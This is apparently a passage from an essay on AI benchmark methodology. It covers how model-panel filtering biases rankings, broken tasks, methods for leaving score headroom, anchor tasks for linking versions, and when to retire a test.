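Many benchmarks filter tasks with a panel of models instead of one. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps those that fewer than half of its panel solve. A model's vote changes the outcome only when the rest of the panel leaves a task right at the threshold. The benchmark then keeps the task if the model fails it and drops the task if the model solves it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows that a model's vote therefore can't raise its own score on the answers used for the vote. In simulations with random panels, voting lowered a model's score by an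 average of 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 points with 96.

Li also scored the models on their answers to a differently worded prompt. These answers hadn't counted in the vote, and with eight models the penalty was 1.24 points, about a third as large as before. That suggests much of the original penalty was bad luck, although the new wording may also have changed which tasks are hard for a model. When half of the panel came from one family of models, the other models in that family were penalized too, losing 0.66 points relative to similar models from other families.

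These effects are small enough to matter only in close rankings, but filtering with a single model can do more damage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering. The filter also kept an unusually large share of examples whose correct answer people disagreed about.

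Selecting the tasks that a model fails also raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible. A model that passes 90% of the others fails 95 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones, so 34% of the selected tasks are broken. If a better model passes 98% of the sound tasks, 72% of the tasks it fails are broken. Failed tasks therefore need more careful checking as models improve.

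One way to check a filter is to test outside models on the tasks it discarded. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about workplace documents, discarded tasks that all three of its panel models had solved. Two outside models solved 92% and 95% of a sample of these, compared with 59% and 50% of the tasks it kept, so the discarded tasks were easy for strong models in general. Discarding them still lowered the panel's scores slightly more than the outside models' scores, because the panel models had solved all of them.

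Selecting groups of tasks instead of single tasks also reduces the role of luck. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the groups with the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A ranking that includes those three models should still list them separately, as Li recommends for any model used in the filtering or from the same family as one that was.

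### Ways to gain headroom

Evaluators have five main ways to leave room for higher scores, and each has costs:

| Method | Comparability | Realism | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended scores | Scores can shift when the reference improves | One number leaves out other qualities | Each problem needs its own scoring program |
| Longer tasks | Human times become less certain | Closer to real projects | Many hours of expert work per task |
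| Generated variants | Good if the variants are equally hard | Variants repeat the same idea | Cheap once the generator exists |
| Scheduled replacement | Every edition has different tasks | Tasks can follow current work | New tasks for every edition |
| Private test sets | Good while the tasks stay secret | No different from public tasks | The owner has to run the tests |

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 open-ended problems whose best possible solutions are unknown. In one, a program must pack irregular shapes into as small a grid as possible. A human expert's packing filled 87% of its grid, and GPT-5's filled 47%. On the 107 problems adapted from programming contests, human experts scored 95.41 out of 100 and the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 29.37. The models had to write each program without running it, so agents with tools might have done much better.

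The problems are open-ended, but these scores still have a maximum. In another problem, a program draws a map of N countries on the smallest possible square grid, with the right countries touching. Its score is

score = 100 × (6 − R) / (6 − R′), limited to between 0 and 100

where R is the width of the grid divided by N, and R′ is the same ratio for the human solution, here 1.5. A program with R = 3 scores 67. One with R = 1.2 beats the human but scores 100, the same as the human. If the evaluator then makes 1.2 the new reference, the program with R = 3 falls to 63 without having changed. Publishing the raw ratio avoids both problems, as publishing cycle counts does for the take-home.

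*FrontierCS 2*, from October 2026, deletes a research paper's main contribution from the code released with the paper and gives the agent five hours to write something better. A run passes only if it beats the original code on every measure and every hidden workload. Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, and on 16 of the 48 tasks no agent passed.

Some of that headroom may not exist. An ordinary reference solution proves that a task is solvable, but the original code doesn't, because a solution has to beat it. One unsolved task requires video generation at least 4% faster than the original with almost the same image quality, and the paper reports no solution that achieves this. A single score can also leave out relevant qualities. On a circuit-design task described by Mang and colleagues, the largest passing circuit ranked first because the score rewarded speed and ignored size.

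The 31 longest tasks in METR's January 2026 suite each take people eight hours or more, so three successful human attempts at each would require at least 744 hours of work. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

A generator can produce unlimited variants of the packing problem by changing the number and shapes of the pieces. This prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a model with a good packing method can use it on every variant. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between 14 benchmarks built from templates and 46 others. Variants are more useful for testing consistency, as Humanity's First Exam does, than for keeping an evaluation hard.

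**Scheduled replacement.** SWE-rebench regularly adds new GitHub problems, but a model's score may then rise only because one month's tasks are easier.

*FrontierCS 2* has more than 100 private tasks in addition to its 48 public ones. Comparing scores on the two sets could help reveal leaked answers, but keeping a task private doesn't make it harder, so private tasks also need one of the other methods.

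### Linking scores across versions

Scores from a new version aren't directly comparable with old ones, but shared tasks can link the two. Test designers call these tasks anchors.

Suppose an evaluator ran model A only on the old version and model B only on the new one, and the two versions share 20 equally difficult tasks. A passes 12 of these and B passes 16, so their odds of passing are 1.5 and 4, and B's odds are 2.67 times A's. In the logistic model, that ratio is the same for tasks of any difficulty. If B passes half of the new tasks, its odds there are 1, so A's odds on them would be 1 / 2.67 = 0.375, a pass rate of 27%. With only 20 shared tasks, this estimate is very rough. Its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 61%, even if B's 50% is exact.

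Several things can break the link:

- The anchors' answers leak. B then passes them from memory, and the calculation makes A look weaker than it is.
- Someone edits the anchors or their graders. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, which left about 100 unchanged.
- The scaffold or the budget changes, so the same task is no longer equally hard.
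- Both models pass all the anchors, which then say nothing about the difference between them.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that anchors only need to be stable as a group, so one can become easier if another becomes harder. Leaks don't cancel out like this, because they make every affected task easier.

Models can also serve as anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that evaluators can run the same models on every task, which is rarely feasible with human test-takers. But this approach requires enough models, and developers eventually withdraw old ones.

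*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) links the January version of METR's time-horizon measurements to the previous one, using seven models measured on both. A model with twice another's time horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. Converting the old results with a single factor would keep that ratio at two and so distort the growth rate. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 models measured on both versions to reliably detect a 10% departure from a constant factor. METR lists the two versions separately, with results for the old one up to November 2025.

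Mang and colleagues propose making *FrontierCS* harder by tightening time limits, using harder inputs or improving the human references, and say this would keep scores comparable. But all three changes can lower the score of an unchanged program even when the problem text stays the same, so the evaluator would have to rerun or regrade the old models' solutions under the new rules.

### Retiring a test

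*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, memorized answers, a high error rate and outdated content. These problems need different responses.

A saturated capability test can become a regression test once an agent solves nearly every task on every trial and its passes have been shown to be legitimate. Leaked answers also make a test worse at detecting regressions, because a model could still recall a fix after an update had damaged its ability to debug. If the graders are wrong, the owner should repair them and regrade the stored trials, or drop the affected tasks. The owner should also retire a test if nobody needs the skill it measures any more. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the rules for revision and retirement when designing the benchmark, before anyone knows which models would benefit.

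A test that no longer works for one purpose can also still be useful for another. The original take-home stopped working for hiring, but it still separates strong models as a public challenge. Employers may also keep a question that models have beaten when they have nothing better, which is why Hume's team still uses its live question from 2023.

Someone has to be responsible for these decisions, and after trying several arrangements, Anthropic found that it worked best to have a dedicated team run the infrastructure while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks with Claude Code's help. More contributors mean more reviewing, however. In the Terminal-Bench 3 record, 555 of 1,081 submissions had been closed without being accepted. Reviewers couldn't have identified flawed tasks from pass rates alone,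 because agents passed ambiguous tasks only 17% of the time on average and broken ones 18%, and rates that low could easily be mistaken for real difficulty.

Old tests are worth running because they catch regressions, provide anchors for new versions of the test, and can still separate small, cheap models after the best ones have saturated them. If a developer has withdrawn an old model, its scores on the old test may be the only way to compare it with a new one.

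The main argument against keeping tasks that an agent nearly always passes is the cost of running them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tries to cut the number of tasks roughly in half by keeping those with pass rates between 30% and 70%, which are the most informative about a model's ability. This works for ranking models, but a regression suite needs the tasks that the agent nearly always passes. A developer can save money on regression tests by running a random sample after small updates and the full suite before a release.
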